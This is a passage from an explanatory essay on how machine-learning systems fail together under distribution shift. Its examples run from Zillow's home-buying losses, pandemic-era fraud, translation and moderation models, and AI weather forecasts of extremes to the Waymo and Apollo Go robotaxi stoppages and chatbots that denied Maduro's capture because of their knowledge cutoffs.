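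Zillow's managers also made choices that increased the loss. They bought more than three homes for each one they sold that quarter, which added over 6,600 homes to the company's inventory. When they paused purchases in October, they blamed a backlog of renovations and a lack of capacity. A backlog delays sales, so each forecast has to look further ahead, which makes it less reliable. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* lists the money tied up in the homes as a second reason for the closure. The forecasts were probably a cause of the loss, but Zillow would have lost much less with the same model if it had bought fewer homes or lowered all its offers by a few per cent.

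The link to the pandemic is also weak. Zillow named COVID-19 and an imbalance between supply and demand among its reasons for the closure, according to The Truth About Mortgage's *Zillow Offers Shuts Down Because It Can’t Forecast Future Home Prices*. But the closure came more than a year and a half after the first lockdowns, so Zillow had had time to retrain its models on pandemic prices.

### New words and covered faces

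The pandemic affected the systems Facebook uses to translate users' posts. Joelle Pineau, one of the heads of the company's AI research, said that the language of COVID-19 was new to these systems and that her colleagues had to adapt them quickly (Pressman, 2020, *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*). A translation model learns mainly from texts that people have already translated, so it can't learn to translate the name of a new disease until such texts include it. If a familiar word takes on a new meaning, the model can also mistranslate it with high confidence, using the old meaning.

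This was a failure of a shared component, since users all over the world relied on Facebook's systems and began to write about the same disease within a few weeks. Pineau gave no error rates, but the failure was probably mild, because most words in a post about the pandemic are ordinary and a reader can often guess what a badly translated term means.

Teradata had a similar problem with a product that analyses video from cameras in shops. Its models detect people partly by their faces, so they began to miss people wearing masks. A Teradata manager told Gizmodo that performance had declined but did not say by how much. Every retailer that bought the product would have had this problem as soon as customers put on masks, however different the retailers' shops were.

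### Losing the people who correct the models

At the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, a model recommends clothes to thousands of stylists, who choose what to send each customer. When the pandemic raised sales of yoga pants, leggings and similar clothes by 350%, the stylists relied more on their own judgement. Pressman quotes the company's director of data science as saying that having people there helped. Santander's head of payments strategy told FF News that the bank's fraud models had always needed human intuition to guide them.

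But a lockdown can also take away the people who catch a model's mistakes. In the Omdia study, 79% of the British respondents said remote working had a high or major impact on their ability to prevent financial crime. Many banks kept their investigation software on office computers, and fewer than a third of fraud executives rated their systems as effective for working from home. The same event therefore gave investigators more false alarms and made each one slower to check. A bank that relies on its staff as a fallback should not assume that model failures and staff shortages are independent.

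In March 2020 YouTube, Facebook and Twitter sent human moderators home and relied more on automated removal. YouTube had normally used software to find videos that might break its rules and people to make many of the final decisions. With fewer people available, it chose to let the software remove more videos without review rather than leave more harmful videos up.

YouTube's own figures show the effect:

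| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6.1 million | about 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos restored after appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Appeals grew roughly in line with removals, but YouTube restored the video in twice as large a share of them as before. It probably removed more videos wrongly than it restored, since uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals and some of the rest must also have been mistakes. The software had not necessarily become less accurate. It could have made the same mistakes in February, when moderators would have corrected many of them before the video was removed. In that case, a test of the software alone would not have revealed the problem.

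### Who reported failures, and why

Omdia carried out its study for FICO, a company that sells fraud-detection software. FICO (2021) announced the British results under a headline about a "Fraud and Money Laundering Surge", yet over 70% of the British institutions had seen no notable change in fraud attacks. The British sample was only 14 people, according to the journalist Owain Thomas (2021) in *Fraud and AML detection challenged by changing lifestyles and home working*, so the 79% who had trouble with remote working were 11 executives.

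Feedzai (2020) announced that the pandemic had increased the fraud rate by 60%. That may be true of its own clients, but official figures for card fraud in Europe and Australia barely changed that year. Featurespace advertised that customers of a fraud score it had built with the payment company TSYS saw "a net fraud reduction of 70%", but did not say what it was comparing them with.

Vendors also drew opposite lessons from the same event, each in favour of its own product. Featurespace argued that manually retrained models could hardly keep up with such rapid changes, so banks needed models that learn by themselves. An article in The Paypers' *Fraud management during challenging times* argued that machine learning could not adapt quickly enough by itself, so merchants should combine it with human experts. Renshaw said that Feedzai's models had been stable, but in Finance Derivative's *Using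 Robust Machine Learning Models to Counter Fraud in a Pandemic* he used the Bank of England's findings to argue that companies needed more robust ones. Both of his claims can be true if other companies' models failed and Feedzai's did not, but Feedzai also had a commercial interest in customers believing this.

Journalists reported failures more than successes, because a model that keeps working is not news. The Benton Institute notes that Pactera Edge, an AI consultancy, told one reporter that "automation is in tailspin", while others in the same article said their systems were just about holding up. Finextra ran the headline *Bank machine learning models hit hard by Covid* on a survey in which about two thirds of banks did not report any harm to their models' performance.

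Public reports can overstate how many companies had trouble. Suppose the pandemic harmed the models of 30 companies out of 100. If half of those 30 report it publicly, and only one in twenty of the other 70 report that their models were unaffected, there will be 15 reports of failure and three or four of success. Someone who reads all of them would conclude that about 80% of companies had trouble, when the true figure is 30%.

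Some accounts deserve more trust because the companies had little to gain from them. Instacart published a large drop in its own service's performance, and Teradata admitted that masks had hurt a product it was still selling. Companies can also have reasons to hide failures. A bank that announced which payments its fraud model could no longer judge would help criminals, so some of the worst failures of 2020 may never have become public.

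## Controlled tests on data from a changed world

In 2020, companies' customers, suppliers and staff changed their behaviour at once, which made it hard to tell how much of a failure was due to the model. Controlled tests can separate the causes because researchers choose what changes and keep everything else the same.

### Training on the past, testing on the future

The simplest design is a time split. Researchers train a model on records up to a certain date, but hold back some records from that period. They then test the model on the held-back records and on records from later years. If it gets 90% of the held-back records right and 75% of the later ones, its accuracy has dropped by 15 percentage points.

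A drop in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model went out of date or the later records were simply harder to predict. To find out, researchers can train a second model on newer records and test both models on the same later records. If the first model's accuracy fell from 90% to 75% and the second model gets 88% right, the first model's age explains 13 of the 15 points lost.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) trained models on earlier data and tested them on later data in six tasks. Models had to tell male from female students in American yearbook photos, recognise land use in satellite images, predict deaths and readmissions among hospital patients, and sort news headlines and research papers by subject. For the yearbooks, the training photos dated from before 1970 and the test photos from after. Across the tasks, performance was 20% lower on average on the later data.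 None of the 13 training methods tested closed the gap, including some meant to find patterns that hold in every period.

The tasks involve both main types of shift. Hairstyles and clothes in yearbook photos change over the decades, which is mostly covariate shift. The research papers also show concept shift, because a title about attacks on neural networks once suggested a paper on computer security but later more often suggested one on machine learning.

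Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how much models usually lose over time. They also kept only gradual shifts and left out sudden ones, so their results are better evidence that gradual decline is hard to prevent than of what happens in the week of a trigger event.

### Six years of hospital admissions

In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used the records of an emergency department in Perth, Western Australia, to simulate running a model there. They trained the model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients the hospital would admit. They then tested it quarter by quarter on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, so the changes in the data were real.

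The model still ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.860 in the training period and an average of 0.875 afterwards. But a hospital can also add up the patients' probabilities to estimate how many beds it will need, and the average daily error in that estimate rose from 0.04 beds to 7.42.

Both results are possible because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. The department saw about 208 people a day. If the model had put every patient's chance of admission 3.6 percentage points too high, the ranking would have stayed the same, but the predicted total would have been about 7.5 beds too high.

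The rise from 0.04 overstates the damage, because a model's predictions nearly always add up to the right total on the data it was fitted to. It is fairer to compare the original model with models that the researchers retrained over the years and tested on the same visits. Those had an average error of 4.0 beds when retrained every six months and 4.5 when retrained every three months, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The original model's age therefore explains roughly 3 of its 7.4 beds of error.

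The error in the bed count grew over the six years despite retraining. Each round of retraining used all earlier records, so the newest ones made up only a small part of the data. Performance was worst in the first quarter of 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19. A hospital that retrains every six months can go through most of such a wave before its model is trained on any data from it.

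### Models that differ only by chance

Training the same kind of model twice on the same records usually gives two slightly different models, because training starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in random order. Both depend on a setting called the random seed.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose that in a bank's 2019 records, almost all online payments happen at night, almost all night-time payments are online, and many of these payments are fraudulent. One fraud-detection model may learn to rely on the hour and another on whether the payment was online, and both do equally well on the 2019 data. When a lockdown makes honest customers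 shop online during the day, the second model blocks many of their payments and the first does not.

D'Amour and colleagues trained an image model 50 times to name the object in a photograph, using the same training photographs each time and changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the models averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A model's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

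The choice of seed therefore mattered much more on changed data, but all 50 models still did badly, losing about 56 points on average. A model two standard deviations better than average would still have lost about 51. Training separate models would not have prevented most of this loss.

The researchers also took one large pretrained model and adapted it 30 times to the same task, again varying only random choices. This resembles companies that each adapt the same foundation model. They tested both groups on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show everyday objects in unusual positions and settings:

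| | 50 models trained separately | 30 models adapted from one pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Correct on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Two models disagree on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Two models disagree on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |
| Two models give the same wrong answer on ObjectNet | at least 23% | at least 23% |

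The last row follows from the others. When two models agree, either both are right or both give the same wrong answer. The separately trained models agreed on 49.1% of the ObjectNet pictures, and both were right on at most 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23.2%.

When one of the separately trained models was wrong, another therefore made the same mistake at least 31% of the time. For the models adapted from one pretrained model, the figure was at least 47%. For two unchanged copies of one model, it would be 100%. The pretrained model was also larger and had learned from more data, so the higher figure may not come only from the shared starting point. The result still shows that adapting a shared component separately can leave many of its mistakes in place.

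D'Amour and colleagues found similar problems in medical models. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, and the versions' AUROC varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on photographs from familiar cameras. Two of the versions gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. A clinic that bought the new camera could not have learned from the original test which version was safer to use.

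### Accuracies that fall together

When data shifts, many different models lose accuracy by an amount that can often be predicted from their accuracy on ordinary data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical ones to large neural networks, and tested them on ordinary and shifted data. They plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted data against its accuracy on the ordinary data, using a scale that stretches out the values near 0% and 100%. For many of the shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

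In one test, the researchers trained 162 models to recognise land use in satellite images from 2002 to 2013, then tested them on images from 2016 to 2018 in the region where each model did worst. The models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones, and a straight line relating the two accuracies explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on the new images. Models of different sizes and training lengths fell on the same line.

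This is strong evidence of shared exposure, because models that have little in common except their training data lose accuracy together. However, it doesn't show that they fail on the same images. Suppose two models each fall from 90% to 70% accuracy. At least one of them is right on every image if they make their mistakes on different images, but both are wrong on 30% of images if they make them on the same ones. If the two models serve different organisations, staff have the same number of mistakes to correct in both cases. The difference matters if one organisation uses one model to check the other, which was also the point of the Knight–Leveson experiment.

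Miller and colleagues found an exception to this pattern in models that look for tumours in images of breast tissue. They tested the models on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data and that stained and photographed its slides differently. Models that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Using separate models would have given real protection here, since some lost almost no accuracy, but their scores at the original hospitals could not have shown which ones.

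Disagreements between separately trained models can also serve as a warning. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested using them to estimate accuracy on unlabeled, shifted data. On two sets of images, the order of the estimates closely matched the order of the true accuracies, with rank correlations of 0.979 and 0.926, where 1 is a perfect match. A bank could use this method in the first week of a lockdown, before its fraud labels arrive. The method would not work for copies of one model, and it would miss mistakes that separate models share.

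A single model may also be able to recognise that an input is unfamiliar and pass it to a fallback. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image models and found that detection of unfamiliar inputs improved as ordinary accuracy rose to about 76%, then got slightly worse as accuracy rose further. Some training techniques that raise ordinary accuracy seem to make familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart.

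### Weather models without strong cyclones

AI weather models are useful for testing the effects of shared training data. Different teams build them, but many learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining old observations with a physics-based model. If a kind of storm is missing from ERA5, it is missing from the training data of all these models.

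To find out what such a gap does, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, made one themselves. They trained a weather model called FourCastNet on several versions of the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, with five random seeds for each version:

- The full data.
- The data without strong tropical cyclones. The researchers removed every moment at which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly corresponds to a storm of Category 3 or above on the five-point hurricane scale.
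- The data without a quarter of all moments, which the researchers picked at random from those without strong cyclones. This version was as small as the previous one, so they could tell the effect of the missing storms from that of having less data.
- Two versions without strong cyclones in only one region, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific.

The 25 resulting models were tested on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. All of them forecast everyday global weather about equally well. The models trained on the full data and on the randomly reduced data also forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, but somewhat underestimated their strength. Stronger storms have lower pressure, and the models trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa, although the pressure in these storms fell below 970. If the forecast began when a storm was already stronger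 than any tropical storm in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers ran 255 forecasts with these models, using five seeds and 51 slightly different starting conditions. Every forecast showed the storm weakening at first, but Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. A forecaster who trusted the forecasts because they agreed would have been badly misled.

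No test on ordinary weather would have revealed this flaw, and retraining the model with another seed did not remove it. The tumour models differed at the new hospital because their training data fit both good and bad ways of reading a slide, whereas the cyclone models all lacked the same information. Training models separately seems to protect more against flaws that arise by chance during training than against gaps in the data.

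Training on strong cyclones from other regions did help. Models that lacked strong cyclones from only one region forecast storms there much better than models that lacked them from every region. The version without strong Western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13 storms in that region. Many storms outside the tropics had equally low pressure, but training on them didn't help, probably because they get their energy in a different way. The French grid forecasters had similarly benefited from Italian data because people in both countries were reacting to a lockdown.

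Sun and colleagues tested only one design of weather model, and the models now in use were trained on data that includes strong cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed ECMWF's physics-based forecasts by a wider margin near the cyclones than worldwide. The two studies are compatible, since a model can forecast strong cyclones well after training on them even if it would forecast them badly without that training.

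### Record-breaking weather

Researchers can also test weather models on real events outside the range of their training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) divided the world's land into small cells and looked for weather in 2020 that broke a cell's record for that month in ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were far fewer separate events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

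Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models mostly had smaller errors when all weather was included. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length, especially in the first five days. The AI models predicted too few records, and the more an event exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data, and they expected the same of newer AI models that give probabilities.

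They also found that the AI models' record forecasts were positively correlated with each other, and took this as a sign that the models make errors on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. A positive correlation is weak evidence for this, because models that are often right will agree even if their errors are independent. For example, if each model's record forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 with the actual outcomes and their errors are otherwise unrelated, the forecasts will have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other. In that case, only a correlation above 0.49 would point to shared errors. The fact that all three models underestimated records in the same way is stronger evidence.

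Two groups replied in October 2026 that this underestimation is not necessarily a failure to extrapolate. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train models like GraphCast to minimise squared error, which makes them forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and temperatures of 37 °C and 41 °C are equally likely. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is 39 °C, even though there is a 50% chance of a new record. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) adds that if researchers look only at the days when records occurred, even a perfect forecast of the average would underestimate bigger records by more.

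This explains why the AI models underestimated records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single run of a physics model, so it forecasts one possible outcome instead of an average. In the example, such a run gives 37 °C or 41 °C with equal probability. On days that reach 41 °C, it is either exactly right or 4 degrees too low, so on average it is 2 degrees too low, just like the AI forecast. Its root-mean-square error is larger, at 2.8 degrees compared with 2, so HRES must have had some other advantage.

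HRES's advantage over the AI models could come from better physics or from the data that the researchers treated as the truth. Zhang and colleagues identified the records in ERA5, then measured the AI models' errors against ERA5 and HRES's errors against ECMWF's operational analysis. That analysis seems to have been slightly less extreme for the heat and cold records, which made it easier for HRES to match. HRES still did better than the AI models when they used the operational analysis for everything, although that analysis comes from the same system as HRES. The choice of reference data matters a lot, since the operational analysis contained 338,235 wind records for 2020, more than six times as many as ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the 2020 forecasts and found that changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking of the models.

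Both replies avoid the problem of averages by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles on heat records over land in 2022. They compared them with ECMWF's physics ensemble, both as it comes and after a standard statistical correction:

| | Physics ensemble | Corrected physics ensemble | WeatherGen (AI) | WeatherNext 2 (AI) |
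|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | n/a | 14% | 21% | 24% |

The first row shows missed records most clearly, but by that measure the simple correction helped as much as replacing the physics ensemble with AI, partly because the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. The AI ensembles kept a clear lead on the Brier score, which penalises false alarms as well as misses.

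These records may not all have been new to the AI models. Wessel and colleagues counted anything above the maximum for 1979–2017 as a record, but the WeatherNext 2 forecasts that Van Velthoven and colleagues used came from a version trained on data up to 2021. If Wessel and colleagues used the same version, it could have learned from heat in 2018–2021 above that maximum. Van Velthoven and colleagues largely avoided this problem by counting only what exceeded the records up to 2021. They still found that four AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every forecast length from two to ten days. The AI ensembles' lead grew as heat records became more extreme but shrank as wind records did.

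The replies make it much less likely that training on ERA5 leaves every AI model unable to forecast record heat. Some models may be able to forecast it because a local record is often ordinary weather elsewhere. London's hottest day on record would be unremarkable in Seville, and the cyclone experiment suggests that models can apply what they learn from one region to another. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now also testing AI models that give probabilities.

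However, AI models can have better average scores and still miss the same events. In *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), all the AI models tested had trouble predicting the lowest temperatures of severe freezes many days ahead. Either they all tend to forecast temperatures that are too warm, or freezes are hard for any model to predict that early. Most AI weather models also start their forecasts from an analysis produced by a physics-based system, so an error in that analysis could affect many of them on the same day, even if they were trained on different data.

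### Changes nobody has thought of

Researchers can only test for changes they have thought of. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones because they already knew these were dangerous and rare.

Researchers can also invent events that haven't happened. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and set as its target a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the American coast in 2012. It then used a weather model to calculate which small changes to Fiona's starting conditions would bring the forecast closer to the target. The resulting storm followed a path like Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. The method also worked for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

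This produces storms worse than any on record that developers can use to test or train other models. But Hakim and Agrawal still had to choose the target, and they took it from a past storm. The invented storm is also only as realistic as the weather model that produced it. If that model shares a fault with the model being tested, the test may not reveal that fault.

Testers can apply artificial changes, such as random noise, without imagining a particular event, but models can react to them differently than to real ones. Miller and colleagues found that the straight-line pattern that held for later satellite images did not hold when they added random noise to pictures. Testing its fraud model on randomly altered 2019 payments would have shown a bank how the model performs when the data contains errors, but not how it would perform during a lockdown.

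## One model in many places: robotaxis and chatbots

Every car in a fleet of driverless taxis runs the same driving software, and millions of people can use one chatbot model on the same day. Between December 2025 and March 2026, two robotaxi fleets stalled in traffic and two well-known chatbots gave false answers about a major news event. Unlike in the controlled tests, nobody chose what would change, and the people who had to deal with the results had no warning.

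### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. According to Fortune, that was nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in the city.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a staff member a request to confirm that it should go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

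In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) gave the order of events:

- 12 p.m.: The first signals go dark, and for several hours the cars cross them without notable trouble.
- About 3 p.m.: Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power.
- About 5 p.m.: Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number. Staff take longer to answer, and some cars stand waiting at dark intersections.
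- About 5:55 p.m.: Waymo suspends its service and tries to park the cars or bring them back to the depot.
- The next day: Service resumes, except where the power is still out.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition, which covers cars that can't proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the others, somebody had to retrieve the car, which happened at least 63 times according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure must refer to stops, since it is nearly twice the number of cars in the area.

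Some of the long stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic or erratic drivers. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, at least three quarters of the crossings would have had no long stop. But that is an average over the whole day, and the first five hours went well, so the share of crossings with a long stop was probably much higher in the early evening.

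A few of the stops did serious harm. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Unlike YouTube's moderators, who were sent home because of the pandemic, Waymo's staff were still at work, but the blackout gave them more than they could handle.

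Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* describes a January meeting where Waymo told the regulator that the number of stalled cars was a trade secret. Waymo disclosed the number three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it still declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car.

### How a queue can stall a fleet

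Seven companies that run or develop automated vehicles answered a US senator's questions about their remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). So the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road during a blackout. Each moving car sends a help request on average once every 30 minutes, then stands still until it gets an answer. The staff can clear 20 requests a minute.

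At first all 800 cars are moving, and they send 800 / 30, or about 26.7, requests a minute. That is 6.7 more than the staff can clear, so stopped cars start to accumulate. Stopped cars don't send new requests, which slows the growth of the queue. It stops growing when

moving cars / 30 = 20

This gives 600 moving cars and 200 stopped ones. The staff clear 20 requests a minute, so a car that joins a queue of 200 waits about 10 minutes. The queue grows to about 126 cars after half an hour and 173 after an hour.

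On an ordinary day, each car asks a tenth as often. The fleet sends about 2.7 requests a minute, and almost no car has to wait. Other rates give these results:

| Average driving time between requests | Requests per minute if all 800 cars are moving | Cars stopped | Wait per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 minutes | 2.7 | almost none | almost none |
| 60 minutes | 13.3 | a few | under a minute |
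| 30 minutes | 26.7 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 40 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 600 | 30 minutes |

The staff reach their limit when each car asks for help once every 40 minutes. Requests can therefore rise almost sevenfold, from one per car every 300 minutes to one every 45, with hardly any visible delay. Another 50% increase stops a quarter of the fleet. This may partly explain why Waymo's cars coped with dark traffic signals for five hours before the trouble began, although evening traffic, nightfall or a growing number of dark signals could also explain it.

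The size of the fleet matters as much as how often each car asks for help. If 400 cars each ask once in 30 minutes, they send about 13 requests a minute, which the same staff can easily handle. A company could run 400 cars through a real blackout, find nothing wrong, and then have 200 cars stuck in the next one because it had doubled its fleet. Testing a single car wouldn't reveal the flaw either, since a car that stops at a dark intersection and asks for help is doing what its designers intended.

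The reliability models for pumps and programs don't cover this kind of failure, because they assume that units fail independently once the conditions are known. In a queue, each car's request makes the other cars wait longer, so one delay adds to another even when every car faces the same conditions.

Real streets make this worse, because a stopped car can block the one behind it. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that pictures from the blackout show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff who answer requests in the order they arrive may spend time on cars that are still blocked. Smith suspected that a poor system for sorting requests could lengthen delays well beyond what a shortage of staff would cause, though he wrote the main part of his post before Waymo had explained the backlog.

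Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That can be plenty if cars in different cities need help at different times, but in a blackout hundreds of them request help in the same hour.

### Was the driving software at fault?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' own software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once. He also thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

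Waymo's later disclosures mostly support him. The cars handled dark signals well while the staff could keep up, and Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service after requests surged. In the invented example, the delay has no benefit, because the staff can keep 600 cars moving whether the company has 600 or 800 on the road. The company could take 200 cars off the road at the start without losing any service.

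Still, the software determined when a car should request help. A driving model with higher confidence at dark intersections would have sent fewer requests, and the same staff might have been able to handle them. The blackout therefore triggered a latent flaw in the system of cars, software and staff, even if each part worked as intended.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can react sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). In the example, removing a quarter of the requests would end the queue.

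The software update that brought this change to every car also removed a check by staff. If staff sometimes stopped cars from crossing at the wrong moment, the cars now have to avoid those mistakes themselves, and any weakness in how they judge a dark intersection will affect cars across the city. How much this matters depends on how often staff used to tell a car to wait.

The update also relies on a working connection. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis stopped in the road. Smith pointed out that if the power cut had also taken down wireless communications, the cars could not have received help. They could not have received a notice about the blackout either.

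### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Nobody was hurt. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media said a few stayed inside for nearly two hours (Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026)).

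The fallback failed here as well. One passenger said the system cut off every call he made with the car's emergency button, and that he had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. His account appears in 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report on the service's return to the city four months later.

There was no known blackout, storm or other outside event. The police blamed a "system failure", and by late July neither Baidu nor the government had published the details, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Industry analysts suggested in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) that trouble with the connection to Baidu's servers, or a flaw in the algorithms, had triggered a "safe stop" in the cars. A July commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*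 (2026), states as fact that the cars lost contact with the servers but names no source. Later reports may be repeating the same early guess, so their agreement is only weak evidence that it is correct.

The number of stopped cars doesn't identify the cause. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, so roughly a tenth of the fleet is known to have stopped. The failure of a server that handles only part of the fleet would produce this pattern, but so could a fault in software that every car runs, if some further condition was needed to trigger it or if most of the cars were parked at the time.

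In both incidents, other drivers would have seen identical empty cars standing in the road, but the causes differed. In San Francisco, the streets had changed, and cars got stuck waiting at dark traffic signals. In Wuhan, the streets were apparently normal and something on the company's side had failed, so Waymo's blackout notice would not have helped there. When many copies of a system fail together, the cause may therefore be a server or a faulty update rather than a change in the world.

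Both incidents involved a rule that is reasonable for one car, which is to stop when its software is uncertain or it has lost contact. Stopping is usually safer than driving on in those cases, but a hundred cars stopped on main roads create a new danger for everyone else. Engineers use the term minimal risk condition for the state that an automated car should reach when it can't finish its trip, and Smith has argued for years that the term needs a minimum standard. A draft of a compulsory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires cars to manage with their own systems when communications are unstable or remote help fails. That would address both incidents, because the cars seem to have depended on something outside them.

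Waymo resumed service the next day, while Apollo Go was absent from Wuhan for about four months. The Chinese authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April and reviewed the whole industry until late June. Baidu's rivals run their own software and may not have shared the fault, but they could not get new licences either.

### Asking chatbots about Maduro's capture

At about 2 a.m. in Caracas on 3 January 2026, US forces attacked the city and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. in New York, journalists at the magazine WIRED asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. They used the free versions, as most people do. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports the answers:

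| Chatbot | Knowledge cutoff of the model | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | September 2024 | Wrong: no invasion and no capture |
| Perplexity | not known | Wrong: no invasion and no capture |
| Claude | January 2025 | Correct, after a web search |
| Gemini | January 2025 | Correct, with 15 sources |

ChatGPT's answer was emphatic. It began "That didn't happen" and suggested that the user might have been confused by sensational headlines or misinformation.

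Stuff explains that language models have a knowledge cutoff because companies train them in batches, since training takes weeks or months and a great deal of computing power. The model stays the same between batches while the world changes. Denying that the United States had captured Maduro was correct on 2 January but wrong on 3 January. This concept shift had a precise starting time and affected every copy of the model at once.

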